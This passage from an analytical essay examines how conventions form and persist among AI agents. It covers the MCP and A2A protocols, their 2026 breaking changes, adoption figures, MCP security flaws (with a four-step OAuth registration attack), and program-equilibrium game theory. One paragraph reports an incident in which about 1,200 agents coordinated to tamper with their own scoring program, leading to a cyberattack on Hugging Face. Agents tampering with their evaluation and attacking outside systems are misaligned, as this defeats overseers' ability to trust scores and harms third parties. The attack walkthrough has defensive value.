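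The players' interests are also unusually well aligned, because nobody in a naming game earns more if the group chooses M instead of Q. In the bargaining example from Stastny and colleagues, however, each player did better under a different option. A player who benefits from the present rule has a reason to resist a change even when most others want it. The agents in these experiments could not negotiate over such differences or compensate those who would lose from a change.

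Finally, the language models played for points that had no value outside the game. Real agents have owners who may notice repeated losses, block a suspicious partner or change the instructions of every copy at once. These interventions could protect a good convention from a small hostile group, but they could also change a convention much faster than in a naming game if one company controls enough of the agents.

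Agents can also develop shared practices outside such games. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents organised joint projects to tamper with the program that scored their work, which led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because these agents all worked at one company, the incident provides little evidence about how competing companies' agents would settle on a convention or replace one.

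## Agent protocols since 2024 and the cost of changing them

Unlike the agents in a naming game, companies that adopt MCP or A2A have to rewrite software when the convention changes. Both protocols are less than three years old, but changes to each in 2026 made some older software incompatible with newer software. Those changes are the most direct evidence so far of how hard it is to leave an established agent protocol.

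### What MCP and A2A standardise

Before MCP, developers had to write a separate connection for each pairing of an AI application with a tool. Ten applications and 100 tools could need 10 × 100 = 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one connection to the protocol, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110.

An MCP server is a small program that gives agents tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending an email. The AI application contains an MCP client, which gets a list of available tools from the server. When the model selects one, the client sends the request in a fixed format and the server returns the result.

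A2A covers work that one agent hands to another. An agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, and receives progress updates and then the finished work. The two agents don't have to reveal their plans, tools or instructions. Xiong, Liu and colleagues point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) that this lets companies cooperate without exposing how their agents work, but makes it harder to establish which agent caused a mistake.

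### From separate projects to one foundation

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Its competitor OpenAI began to support MCP across its products in March 2025, which gave OpenAI's users access to tools that developers had already connected for other AI products.

IBM launched its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, and Google launched A2A, another protocol for communication between agents, in April. IBM soon gave ACP to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, and A2A followed in June (Linux Foundation, 2025). In August, Kate Blair of IBM and Todd Segal of Google announced that the two protocols would merge. In *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, Blair and Segal (2025) recall that IBM's team immediately noticed how similar the projects were. *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?*, by Besen and Gutowska, now directs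 ACP's users to instructions for moving to A2A.

ACP merged five months after its launch, before either side had much to lose. Sony and JVC, by contrast, failed to agree on a common video format after Sony had begun preparing its factories.

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI, Google and other companies. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving coding agents instructions about a particular project. A2A joined in August 2026 (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026), so the foundation now hosts the leading protocols for connecting agents to tools and for communication between agents.

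### What the adoption figures count

Estimates of the use of these protocols vary greatly because they count different things. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) searched GitHub (the main code-sharing site) and a directory of MCP servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) looked for servers publicly reachable over the internet and sent each candidate a test message. Other figures come from the organisations behind the protocols, in the Model Context Protocol release announcement (2026), A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) and a membership report by the Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

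| Figure | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,388 MCP servers | February 2026 | Public projects that passed Stein's checks | Stein |
| 177,436 tools | February 2026 | Functions those servers offer, whether or not anyone uses them | Stein |
| 7,973 remote MCP servers | May 2026 (publication) | Servers that answered the test message | Zhou and colleagues |
| Nearly 500 million downloads a month | July 2026 | Installations of MCP's main developer kits, including repeats | Model Context Protocol |
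| More than 150 organisations | August 2026 | Declared supporters of A2A | A2A Protocol |
| 305 members | October 2026 | Organisations in the foundation, whichever of its projects they use | Agentic AI Foundation |

Citing Stein, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond note that MCP had more than 70,000 potential servers within about 15 months, whereas the internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of computers. The comparison exaggerates how much people had committed to MCP. Stein started with 73,338 candidates and kept only about a quarter after removing duplicates, projects with no GitHub stars, and entries that were not working servers with clearly described tools. An MCP server is also a small program, while joining the early internet required a computer and a network connection.

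Downloads are a better sign of interest than the number of servers, but they measure installations rather than use. A single developer's automated tests may install the same kit many times a day, while a company that uses a server over the internet may never download it.

### Layers of a system and remaining rivalries

MCP and A2A mostly do different jobs. A travel agent could use MCP to check its owner's calendar and A2A to ask a hotel's agent for a room. An agent can use both, so the A/B game does not describe the choice between them. Xiong and colleagues likewise describe agent protocols as layers of one system rather than competitors.

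The boundaries between these protocols may not last. An Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the IETF in October 2025, described MCP, A2A and Cisco's AGNTCY project as partly overlapping (IETF, 2025). MCP has since moved closer to what A2A does. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) includes plans for better support for long tasks, for servers that send updates without waiting for a request, and for agents that delegate some of their authority to other agents. A developer who can present a whole agent as an MCP tool may see less need for A2A.

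Companies are also competing to define how agents find services. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) describes Agentic Resource Discovery, a protocol that appeared in the summer of 2026 with authors from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face. A company that controls how agents find services can influence which services they find, so it has a reason to prefer its own design even when a shared one would serve everybody.

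Payments have several competing designs too. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, which shares the initials ACP with IBM's protocol, lets people buy things inside ChatGPT. According to the AI company Solenya, the merchant supplies product information and handles the payment, while OpenAI displays the checkout. The Universal Commerce Protocol also manages checkouts, and the Linux Foundation says it works with the payment protocol AP2, which records cryptographic evidence that the user consented to a purchase. In June 2026 Tech Jack Solutions reported two further approaches to agent payments, one from Visa and OpenAI, with no published explanation of how they would work together.

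A shop can support several payment protocols, so one protocol won't necessarily take the whole market. Translating between them is harder, because a record of consent under one protocol may not be valid under another. The protocols also need basic security work. The Agentic AI Foundation describes research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in three commerce platforms for agents. Some attacks worked whichever AI model the agent used, because even an excellent model cannot compensate for an unsigned payment message.

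Identity is the least settled layer. Edwards (2026), in *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, compared downloads, programming activity and popularity on GitHub in November 2026. Tool access had largely converged on MCP and communication between agents on A2A, but no standard clearly led for proving who an agent is and what its owner has authorised. Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth had the most downloads, but it identifies only the agent making a request, not whom the agent represents. Edwards runs two digital identity companies, so he has an interest in presenting the field as open, but the MCP roadmap also describes agent identity as unfinished work. Cooperation protocols depend on this layer because an agent that makes a commitment needs to prove it has the authority to do so.

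### Two protocols break compatibility

MCP's version of 28 July 2026 removed sessions. Under the previous version, a client first exchanged an opening message with the server, which could issue a session number for the client to include in every later request. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that when a service ran on many machines, a request would fail if it reached a different machine from the one that issued the number, unless the machines shared a record of sessions. With ten machines, no shared record and requests assigned at random, nine out of ten later requests would reach the wrong machine.

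In the new version of MCP, each request contains everything the server needs to process it, so any machine can answer. A server that has to keep track of a shopping basket, for example, gives the model a basket number to include in its next request. Developers had to change programs that relied on session numbers or on an experimental system for long tasks, which MCP replaced with a different design.

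To prepare for the change, the maintainers published a nearly final version on 21 May, which gave developers about ten weeks to test it. Developer kits for four programming languages supported the new version on the day of release. Older clients and servers can keep using earlier versions until both sides support the new one, according to *Stateless MCP*, a guide to the change. Noqta, another guide, describes a tool that converts TypeScript programs automatically.

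MCP also adopted its first formal policy for removing features, which gives developers at least twelve months' notice. Previously, breaking changes could arrive without warning, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. When the maintainers announced the test version, they called the removal of sessions a change "that needed a clean break" and said they did not intend such breaks to become normal (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

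Version 1.0 of A2A, released in March 2026, changed the messages that agents send. An agent still working on a task used to report its status as "working" but now reports "TASK_STATE_WORKING", which a program looking for the exact old word would not recognize. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists many other changes, including new names for most commands.

The developers of A2A's Java kit at first chose not to support the old version, to avoid carrying old code into the first finished release. They later added a compatibility layer, according to Quarkus, the software project that announced the kit. Other kits also support both versions. But the JavaScript kit was not ready until 22 July, four months after the specification, so some developers could not switch to the new version when others did.

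A gradual change is much less disruptive if many agents support both versions. Suppose 30% of agents know only the old version, 10% know only the new one and 60% know both. Two agents chosen at random can't communicate if one knows only the old version and the other knows only the new one, which is true of 2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 6% of pairs. If the agents that know both dropped the old version, 70% would know only the new one, and failures would rise to 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Supporting both versions of a message format is much cheaper than running IPv4 and IPv6 together, because it mostly takes extra code, while IPv4 needs addresses that are in short supply.

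These changes show that MCP and A2A could still replace parts of their design in 2026. They are weaker evidence about a switch to a different protocol, because the same organisations published and maintained both the old and new versions and told users which to choose. A rival would lack that authority and would have to persuade developers to switch. Even where the developer kits support a new version, the servers built with them may not have moved to it.

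### Two security problems and the installed base

Bucknall and colleagues describe two cases in which MCP's existing users made a security improvement harder. The first concerns how a new client application registers with a server. Many MCP servers use OAuth, a system that lets people give a program access to an account without revealing their password. From March 2025 the MCP specification recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the program registers automatically. This suits a system in which any application may need to connect to any server, but many server developers lacked the expertise to make it safe.

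An attack can work as follows:

1. The attacker registers a program with the server and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker tricks someone into opening a link that asks them to approve access.
3. The server sends the approval code to the attacker's address.
4. The attacker exchanges the code for access to the victim's account.

Zhou and colleagues found flaws related to automatic registration in 115 of the 119 MCP servers they tested (96.6%). They had identified 7,973 remote servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised automatic registration. Many of these were duplicates, did not work or were closed to outsiders, which left 119 to test. The result therefore applies to publicly accessible servers that use automatic registration, not to MCP servers in general, and servers inside companies may be better or worse.

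The servers had weaknesses besides automatic registration. Every server tested had at least one flaw. Another 3,233 of the remote servers required no login. Most of those that the researchers examined seemed to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records.

In November 2025 MCP began to recommend that a program publish a description of itself at a web address the server can check, instead of registering automatically. It kept automatic registration as a fallback so that existing software would still work. The July 2026 version marked automatic registration for removal. But MCP's new notice policy, which protects developers from sudden changes, keeps this risky method available until at least July 2027, 20 months after MCP first recommended its replacement.

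The second case concerns MCP servers that run on a user's own computer, which an AI application starts by running a command from its settings. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported that MCP's official kits passed this command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who could alter the settings could run any program on the computer. One proposed fix would have let applications start only verified servers whose authors had published a standard description, called a manifest. No existing local server would have started until its author supplied one.

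Anthropic rejected the claim that this was a flaw in MCP. It held that applications should trust only settings they have reason to trust, and that their developers are responsible for the necessary safeguards. The case therefore shows that a change would have been expensive, but not that Anthropic refused it for that reason. Someone who agreed with Anthropic's division of responsibility would have rejected the fix even if MCP had few users.

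The four changes affected different people:

| Change | Who benefits most | Software that does not change |
|---|---|---|
| MCP removes sessions | Companies that run busy servers | Works with partners that support the old version |
| A2A moves to version 1.0 | Developers who want a stable specification | Works with partners that support the old version |
| MCP replaces automatic registration | People whose accounts are at risk | Works until MCP removes the old method |
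| Applications start only verified servers (not adopted) | People whose computers are at risk | Would have stopped working |

Developers had asked for the removal of sessions because it made their own services cheaper to run and more reliable. The security changes would have required work from developers that mainly benefited their users. Website owners had the same weak incentive to adopt HTTPS until browser warnings gave them a reason of their own. Four cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that developers can quickly replace an agent protocol design that inconveniences them while leaving one that harms users in place.

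### Who can order a change

In the typewriter era, each trained typist had to learn a new keyboard separately, but an AI company can change the protocol its assistant uses for all its customers in one update. This is easiest when customers connect through the company's website or app. Programs that customers run themselves may remain out of date.

Suppose everyone in the A/B game uses A and one company controls 35% of the agents. If the company moves all its agents to B, they earn 2.4 on average instead of 3, but the agents still on A now earn only 2.3. The others therefore gain by switching too, and everyone ends up with 5. The same company could not start a move back to A, because A becomes the better choice only when more than two-thirds of agents use it. A large developer can therefore move a population from the worse standard to the better one more easily than the reverse, provided it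 prefers the better standard and is willing to accept a temporary loss.

Use of MCP servers is also concentrated. In Stein's sample, servers published by established companies such as PayPal and GitHub accounted for less than 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads. If a few hundred such companies updated their servers, much of everyday use would move with them, even if thousands of hobby projects never updated theirs.

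A few organisations control the foundation that hosts the protocols. Its charter allows at most eight members in the top tier, and the same eight have held those places since its launch: Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board. The second tier chooses one more, and the remaining members have no seat. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto charter changes and the admission of new projects. MCP's two lead maintainers are appointed for life and have final authority over its direction.

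This gives the protocols powerful sponsors, who can organise changes that thousands of separate developers could not, and can also block changes. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the maintainers could favour their employers' products or leave out features that would help competitors, though they do not accuse anyone of doing so. Anyone can legally copy MCP and develop it differently, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that such a copy could compete, partly because its most likely supporters already back MCP.

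MCP has nonetheless lost ground to an alternative once. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, recalls that interest in MCP rose sharply in 2025, then fell when developers realised that an agent that can run commands on a computer could do most of the same work. Many turned to Skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for agents. This suggests that the network effect for tool access is only moderate, because an agent can often reach a service without MCP. But Skills also came from Anthropic, so developers who left MCP did not necessarily leave its original sponsor. Willison returned to MCP after the July change and built three programs with it in a week.

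AI also reduces the work of changing software. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Both figures are probably too low because they include only projects that left a clear trace. If each of the 19,388 public servers took a person eight hours to update, the total would be about 155,000 hours, or 78 years of full-time work. If an AI agent did the programming and a person spent 15 minutes checking each result, the human work would fall to less than two and a half years. It would be harder to reduce the work involved in security reviews, contracts and finding someone responsible for a project that its author has abandoned.

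### Machines that outlast their protocols

Software updates are slowest where agents control physical equipment. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) notes that AI models and the tools around them change within days or weeks, while robots, vehicles and medical devices may stay in use for decades. Each update to a medical device may require new safety tests and certification. Updating only some machines leaves the owner with a mixed fleet that is more expensive to maintain, and replacing machines early wastes part of the original investment.

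Morabito and Tatipamula fear "agentic ossification", in which early choices about identity, communication and safety become almost impossible to change. They cite connected household and industrial devices, many of which shipped with fixed passwords or software that owners could not repair. In one case, attackers took over insecure cameras and video recorders to attack other systems.

This argument relies on similar technologies, not on measurements of agent protocols. Public MCP servers are also very different from the case it warns about, since about two-thirds of the tools in Stein's sample are for software development. But the warning matters for policies such as MCP's twelve months of notice, which may be generous for a website but far too short for a surgical robot. Owners could avoid part of the problem by connecting a machine through a gateway that they can update separately. The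 gateway could translate a new message format, but it could not give the machine a security feature that its hardware lacks.

### Learning from old documentation

Language models could make standards harder to replace in a way that earlier technologies did not. A model learns to program partly from existing code and documentation, so it may recommend the standard that appears most often in its training data even when a newer one is better. Developers who accept the recommendation then publish more code that uses the old standard, which later models may be trained on.

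The strength of this effect depends on how models respond to their training data. A model that used each standard in proportion to its share of the code would leave the balance roughly the same, as in the Pólya urn. A model that favoured common choices more strongly would push the market towards one standard. If it chose in proportion to the square of each share, an old standard with 60% of the code would get 69% of the model's output. If the next model learned only from that output and followed the same rule, the old standard's share would rise above 80%. Language models in the naming games tended to repeat whatever was most common in their memory, which gives some reason to expect this stronger response. But choosing a letter from a short record is very different from choosing a protocol after training on millions of documents.

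Articles about A2A from 2025 describe commands and status messages that version 1.0 renamed in 2026. A model trained on those articles may write a program that works only with the old version, and a developer unaware of the change may not notice the problem until the program connects to a newer agent.

Developers can correct this more easily than anyone could retrain a generation of typists. They can give the model the current documentation before it starts, and they can put the required version in an AGENTS.md file. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, more than 60,000 open-source projects had adopted that format by the time the foundation launched. MCP's maintainers now require an automatic test for each addition to the main specification, which should help developers find programs that do not follow the specification.

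These remedies work best when everyone agrees which version is current. A test can detect that a program uses MCP incorrectly, but not that another protocol would have been a better choice. The bias is therefore likely to matter more when protocols compete than when one of them is updated. A new bargaining protocol would start with very little text about it in any model's training data, but it would also have few established rivals that the bias could favor.

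## When cooperative programs fail to match

Hardly anyone uses a protocol for bargaining or commitment yet, so there is no adoption record. But game theorists have studied simple programs that make conditional commitments and worked out which ones cooperate with each other. Some pairs fail to cooperate even though both programs are meant to, and they fail in a different way from a Betamax cassette in a VHS machine.

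The programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator gets | 3 | 0 |
| A defector gets | 4 | 1 |

A player always scores 1 more by defecting, so two players who choose directly both defect and score 1 each. In the program game, they instead submit programs that read each other's code before choosing.

A very short program can change the result by cooperating if the other program's code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. Oesterheld calls it Cooperate with Copies in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) and traces the idea to papers from 1984 and 1988. If both players submit it, they cooperate and each gets 3, without a court, a contract or any prospect of meeting again. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the first player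 gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change.

### Two versions of the same promise

Exact matching makes this cooperation very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment, which has no effect on what a program does, would make the original program defect against the new version. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of exact-matching programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

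Suppose 90% of users have version 1 of the program and 10% have version 2, and each user gets 3 when matched with the same version and 1 otherwise. A user of version 1 gets 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average, while a user of version 2 gets 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. The versions are equally good, so the larger group always has the advantage and the tipping point is one half. Until the smaller group switches to version 1, the population averages 2.64 instead of the 3 it would get if everyone used the same version.

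An ordinary converter fails here, although one would normally help with incompatible standards. A program written to cooperate with both versions is a copy of neither, so both defect against it. It gets 0 from every such meeting, while its partner gets 4, which is more than the partner gets from meeting a copy of itself. By contrast, when someone puts a cassette in the wrong machine, nobody else gains from the mismatch.

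A user could keep both versions and submit whichever one matches the partner, but only if the user knows the partner's version in advance. If the partner can read the whole agent, including the part that chooses between the versions, the agent still isn't a copy of either version.

Barasz and colleagues also consider giving a program a list of others to accept, which they regard as only a partial fix. Version 1.0, for example, cannot list the code of version 1.1, because nobody has written it yet. If version 1.1 cooperates with version 1.0 anyway, it gets 0. If it defects, the two versions are as incompatible as rival products. MCP and A2A could change gradually because newer software could still work with older software, but users of Cooperate with Copies would all have to update at the same moment.

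### Programs that check behaviour instead of text

Other programs avoid this problem by examining what their partner will do, however its author wrote it. Oesterheld compared four of them.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") | It can prove that the other program will cooperate with it |
| CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") | It can prove that if it cooperates, the other program will too |
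| PrudentBot | It can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and also that the other program is likely enough to defect against one that always defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Always with a small probability ε; otherwise it runs the other program against itself and copies the result |

PrudentBot's second test identifies programs that cooperate with everyone, so it defects against them and gets 4, whereas DUPOC cooperates and gets 3. Without the random element in the ε-grounded FairBot, two such programs would simulate each other forever. If ε is 0.1, the chain of simulations ends after ten runs on average.

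Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each waits for proof that the other will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that when they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, around 95% expected the proof search to fail and both programs to defect.

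The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for proving statements. Under the theorem, if a suitable formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. In Oesterheld's argument for DUPOC and the ε-grounded FairBot, S is the statement that FairBot cooperates with DUPOC.

1. If S is provable, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates.
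2. If DUPOC cooperates, so does FairBot, because it either cooperates at random or copies DUPOC.
3. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the definitions of the two programs, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S.
5. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and so does FairBot.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out the same reasoning for two copies of DUPOC.

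Oesterheld proved that any two of the four programs cooperate, and that neither user could gain by submitting a different program, as long as two conditions hold. First, ε must be at most 2/3. Someone who always defects against FairBot gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 3ε, which is more than the 3 from cooperating if ε is greater than 2/3. Second, the probability PrudentBot demands in its second test must be at most 1 − ε.

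These programs therefore don't need a converter or a common author. Barasz and colleagues add that two versions of DUPOC can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different formal systems. This is the best theoretical reason to think that cooperation protocols need not divide users as video formats did.

But none of the four cooperates with Cooperate with Copies, which could stop them from spreading if it spread first. If 90% of users ran the same version of Cooperate with Copies and 10% ran DUPOC, the DUPOC users would get an average payoff of only 1.2. No individual would gain by switching to DUPOC until half the population had switched, even though DUPOC would let people edit their programs without losing their partners' cooperation.

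### When settings clash

The condition on PrudentBot's threshold matters because two sensible designs can fail to reach mutual cooperation over a single number. Suppose FairBot's ε is 0.1, so it defects against an unconditional defector 90% of the time. A PrudentBot that requires a defection probability of at least 0.95 will defect against it. FairBot usually defects in return, but it still cooperates 10% of the time.

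| PrudentBot's threshold | PrudentBot gets | FairBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

Either user could solve the problem alone. PrudentBot's user could lower the threshold to 0.9, or FairBot's user could lower ε to 0.05, which would double the average chain of simulations to twenty runs. But they would first have to discover the cause, and each might instead conclude that the other had submitted an uncooperative program. A published standard for these two numbers would prevent the failure and would be far easier to agree on than a standard for the whole program.

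Limits on computing power may cause failures that are harder to fix. PrudentBot cooperates with DUPOC only if it can prove that DUPOC defects against an unconditional defector, which means proving that DUPOC's own search for a proof fails. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) examines a PrudentBot that can consider only proofs up to a certain length. A proof that no short proof exists may itself exceed that limit, depending on the answer to an open question in logic. If it does, this PrudentBot defects against DUPOC, CIMCIC and even copies of itself.

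Experts can also misjudge what a program will do even after reading its code. Critch and colleagues described a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. They gave it as an easy example of a program that cooperates with unconditional cooperators. Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against everyone if its limit on proof length is large enough. In formal logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" is true whenever I do not cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore satisfy its condition for defecting, and by Löb's theorem, it does defect. So publishing a cooperation protocol's code is not enough for users to know which other protocols it works with.

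### Simulations and similarity scores

Proofs are even harder to find when the other program is a large neural network. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, consider simulation more practical, because a program can run a partner whose workings nobody understands. But with three players, if the simple FairBot simulated both of the others, the number of simulations could grow without end, because each would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.8 when ε is 0.1.

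Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how many rounds they simulate. This allows a much wider range of cooperative outcomes, but it gives users one more thing to agree on. Cooper and colleagues proved that without shared random numbers, simulation cannot achieve everything that exact matching can.

Agents may also be able to cooperate without reading or running each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each agent sees only a score for how different the two agents are, and cooperates if the score is no higher than its threshold. In one example, which has the same payoffs as the game above, the score is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. The payoffs at several thresholds are:

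| First agent's threshold | Second agent's threshold | First gets | Second gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

If both thresholds are 0.5, each agent cooperates half the time. Both users would gain by moving to 1 together. But if one user alone raises the threshold to 0.75, that user's payoff drops from 2 to 1.25, because the agents become less similar and the partner cooperates less. Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is an equilibrium, so users could get stuck at a low one, as in the A/B game. As in that game, users who can talk to each other can agree to move to the option they all prefer, here a threshold of 1.

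### Which programs survive

The compatibility results show what happens when two programs meet, but not which programs people would end up using. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with replicator dynamics, a model in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. In the earlier example, version 1 of Cooperate with Copies earns 2.8, above the average of 2.64, so its share would keep growing until version 2 disappeared.

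Their main library had eight programs:

- CooperateBot and DefectBot always make the same choice.
- DUPOC works as before, while its mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it can prove that its partner will defect.
- TitForTatBot cooperates with any program that would cooperate with CooperateBot.
- OBot cooperates with any program that would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- DBot defects against any program that would cooperate with DefectBot.
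- EBot cooperates with programs that defect against DefectBot but cooperate with CooperateBot or with EBot itself.

The possible equilibria fall into three sets. Duclaux and colleagues used payoffs that were all 1 lower than those in the game above, so the table adds 1 to theirs. The difference does not affect the dynamics.

| Meetings in which both cooperate | Programs in use | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
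| All | DUPOC, alone or with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot or both | 3 |
| 11 in 18 | CooperateBot (1/2), OBot (1/3) and EBot (1/6) | 2.5 |
| None | DefectBot, alone or with OBot | 1 |

Duclaux and colleagues then ran the model from 1,000 random starting populations, and every one reached full cooperation. The starting population affected which programs survived. CooperateBot, DUPOC and TitForTatBot all three survived in 955 runs, only DUPOC and TitForTatBot in 30, only DUPOC in 8, and only CooperateBot and DUPOC in 7. DUPOC's final share ranged from 15% to 100%. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this is first-degree path dependence, because early conditions have a lasting effect but everyone earns 3 whichever programs survive.

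DUPOC is the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium. It protects the others by making defection unprofitable. If a share d of the population uses DUPOC and the rest use CooperateBot, a defector gets 4(1 − d) + d = 4 − 3d on average, which is at most 3 when d is at least one third. TitForTatBot also defects against DefectBot, so when it is present a smaller share of DUPOC can be enough.

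Full cooperation was slightly less common in two variants. In the first, Duclaux and colleagues added two programs, one that defects only against DUPOC and one that defects only against CUPOD. Of the starting populations, 97.5% reached full cooperation. The program that targets DUPOC helps DefectBot because it cooperates with defectors but defects against DUPOC, which keeps them in check. The second variant kept the original eight programs but assumed a different answer to the open question about proof lengths, and 95.9% reached full cooperation. In both variants, nearly all the remaining populations were still stuck in mutual defection after very long runs.

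These results give hope that a population can escape mutual defection. If 99% of a population uses DefectBot and 1% uses DUPOC, the DUPOC users get an average of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.02, slightly more than the defectors' 1. Because DUPOC loses nothing when it meets a defector, it can spread from a very small share of the population.

We can learn less from the simulations about escaping a rival protocol. Their library of programs did not include Cooperate with Copies, whose users would earn far more than a small group of DUPOC users. Random starting populations also tend to contain a fair amount of every program, while a new protocol often has to compete with one that nearly everyone already uses.

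### Disagreement over what is fair

The Prisoner's Dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, and both players value it equally. Many other games have several, and the players disagree about which is best. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like DUPOC and PrudentBot turn such games into bargaining problems without showing how to solve them.

A bargaining rule also differs from a video format because it affects how much each side gets from every later deal. In Stastny and colleagues' example, one option gives the two sides payoffs of 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. By contrast, once every household had a VHS recorder, few people had reason to care that it was not some other format of equal quality.

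Their more elaborate game shows how such a disagreement can turn into conflict. Two agents move around a grid where two coins appear at a time. Both agents must step on one coin together to collect it, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect the other. They earn the most in total if they always take the shared coin, but one agent benefits more from it. A rule meant to make rewards more equal therefore lets the agent that benefits less sometimes take a coin of its own colour.

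Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise total reward and others to balance it against equality. Each agent also learned to punish any partner that broke its rule by minimising that partner's reward. When agents with different rules met, some treated a partner's attempt to be fair as cheating and punished it. The mismatch led these agents to harm each other, whereas a mismatch between a cassette and a recorder only prevents the tape from playing.

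Stastny and colleagues scored each pair from 0 (a complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best result under at least one of the rules). They also tested flexible agents that accept both rules. Before punishing a partner, a flexible agent checks whether the partner is just following the other rule. If so, it picks one of the two rules at random and continues with it.

| First agent's rule | Second agent: total | Second agent: equality | Second agent: either |
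|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same two rules scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when the agents swapped roles, probably because the agents clash only when the less fortunate one values equality. That agent takes private coins that its partner does not think it deserves. A less fortunate agent that cares only about the total leaves those coins alone, so its partner has nothing to punish. A developer who tested the pair in only one arrangement could therefore miss the conflict.

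A protocol could at least exclude unreasonable demands. Stastny and colleagues give the example of two players choosing between an outcome that gives them 15 and 10, respectively, and one that gives them 1 and 11. The second player prefers the second outcome, but no impartial rule would choose it, since it has a lower total and leaves the first player with almost nothing. Excluding such demands still leaves disagreements like the one between (4, 1) and (2, 2), where each side can appeal to a reasonable principle.

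### The cost of tolerance

Suppose each player in the game with payoffs of 4 and 1 or 2 and 2 can either insist on its preferred rule or accept both. Two flexible players settle on each rule half the time. Ignoring any rounds they lose before they agree, the average payoffs are:

| | Second insists on equality | Second accepts either |
|---|---|---|
| First insists on the total | 0 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
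| First accepts either | 2 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

If both players are flexible, the first can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by insisting, and the second can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2. But if both insist, they get nothing. Flexibility therefore moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, where each user wants the other to be flexible. A developer who can be the first to publicly commit to an inflexible agent has an advantage, much as early buyers do in Farrell and Klemperer's New Hampshire Theorem.

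Stastny and colleagues also prove that punishment can make a mismatch permanent. Each player may have a strategy that is optimal under its own rule and punishes any departure from that rule. If the players' rules differ, each eventually treats the other as a cheat, and both keep punishing from then on.

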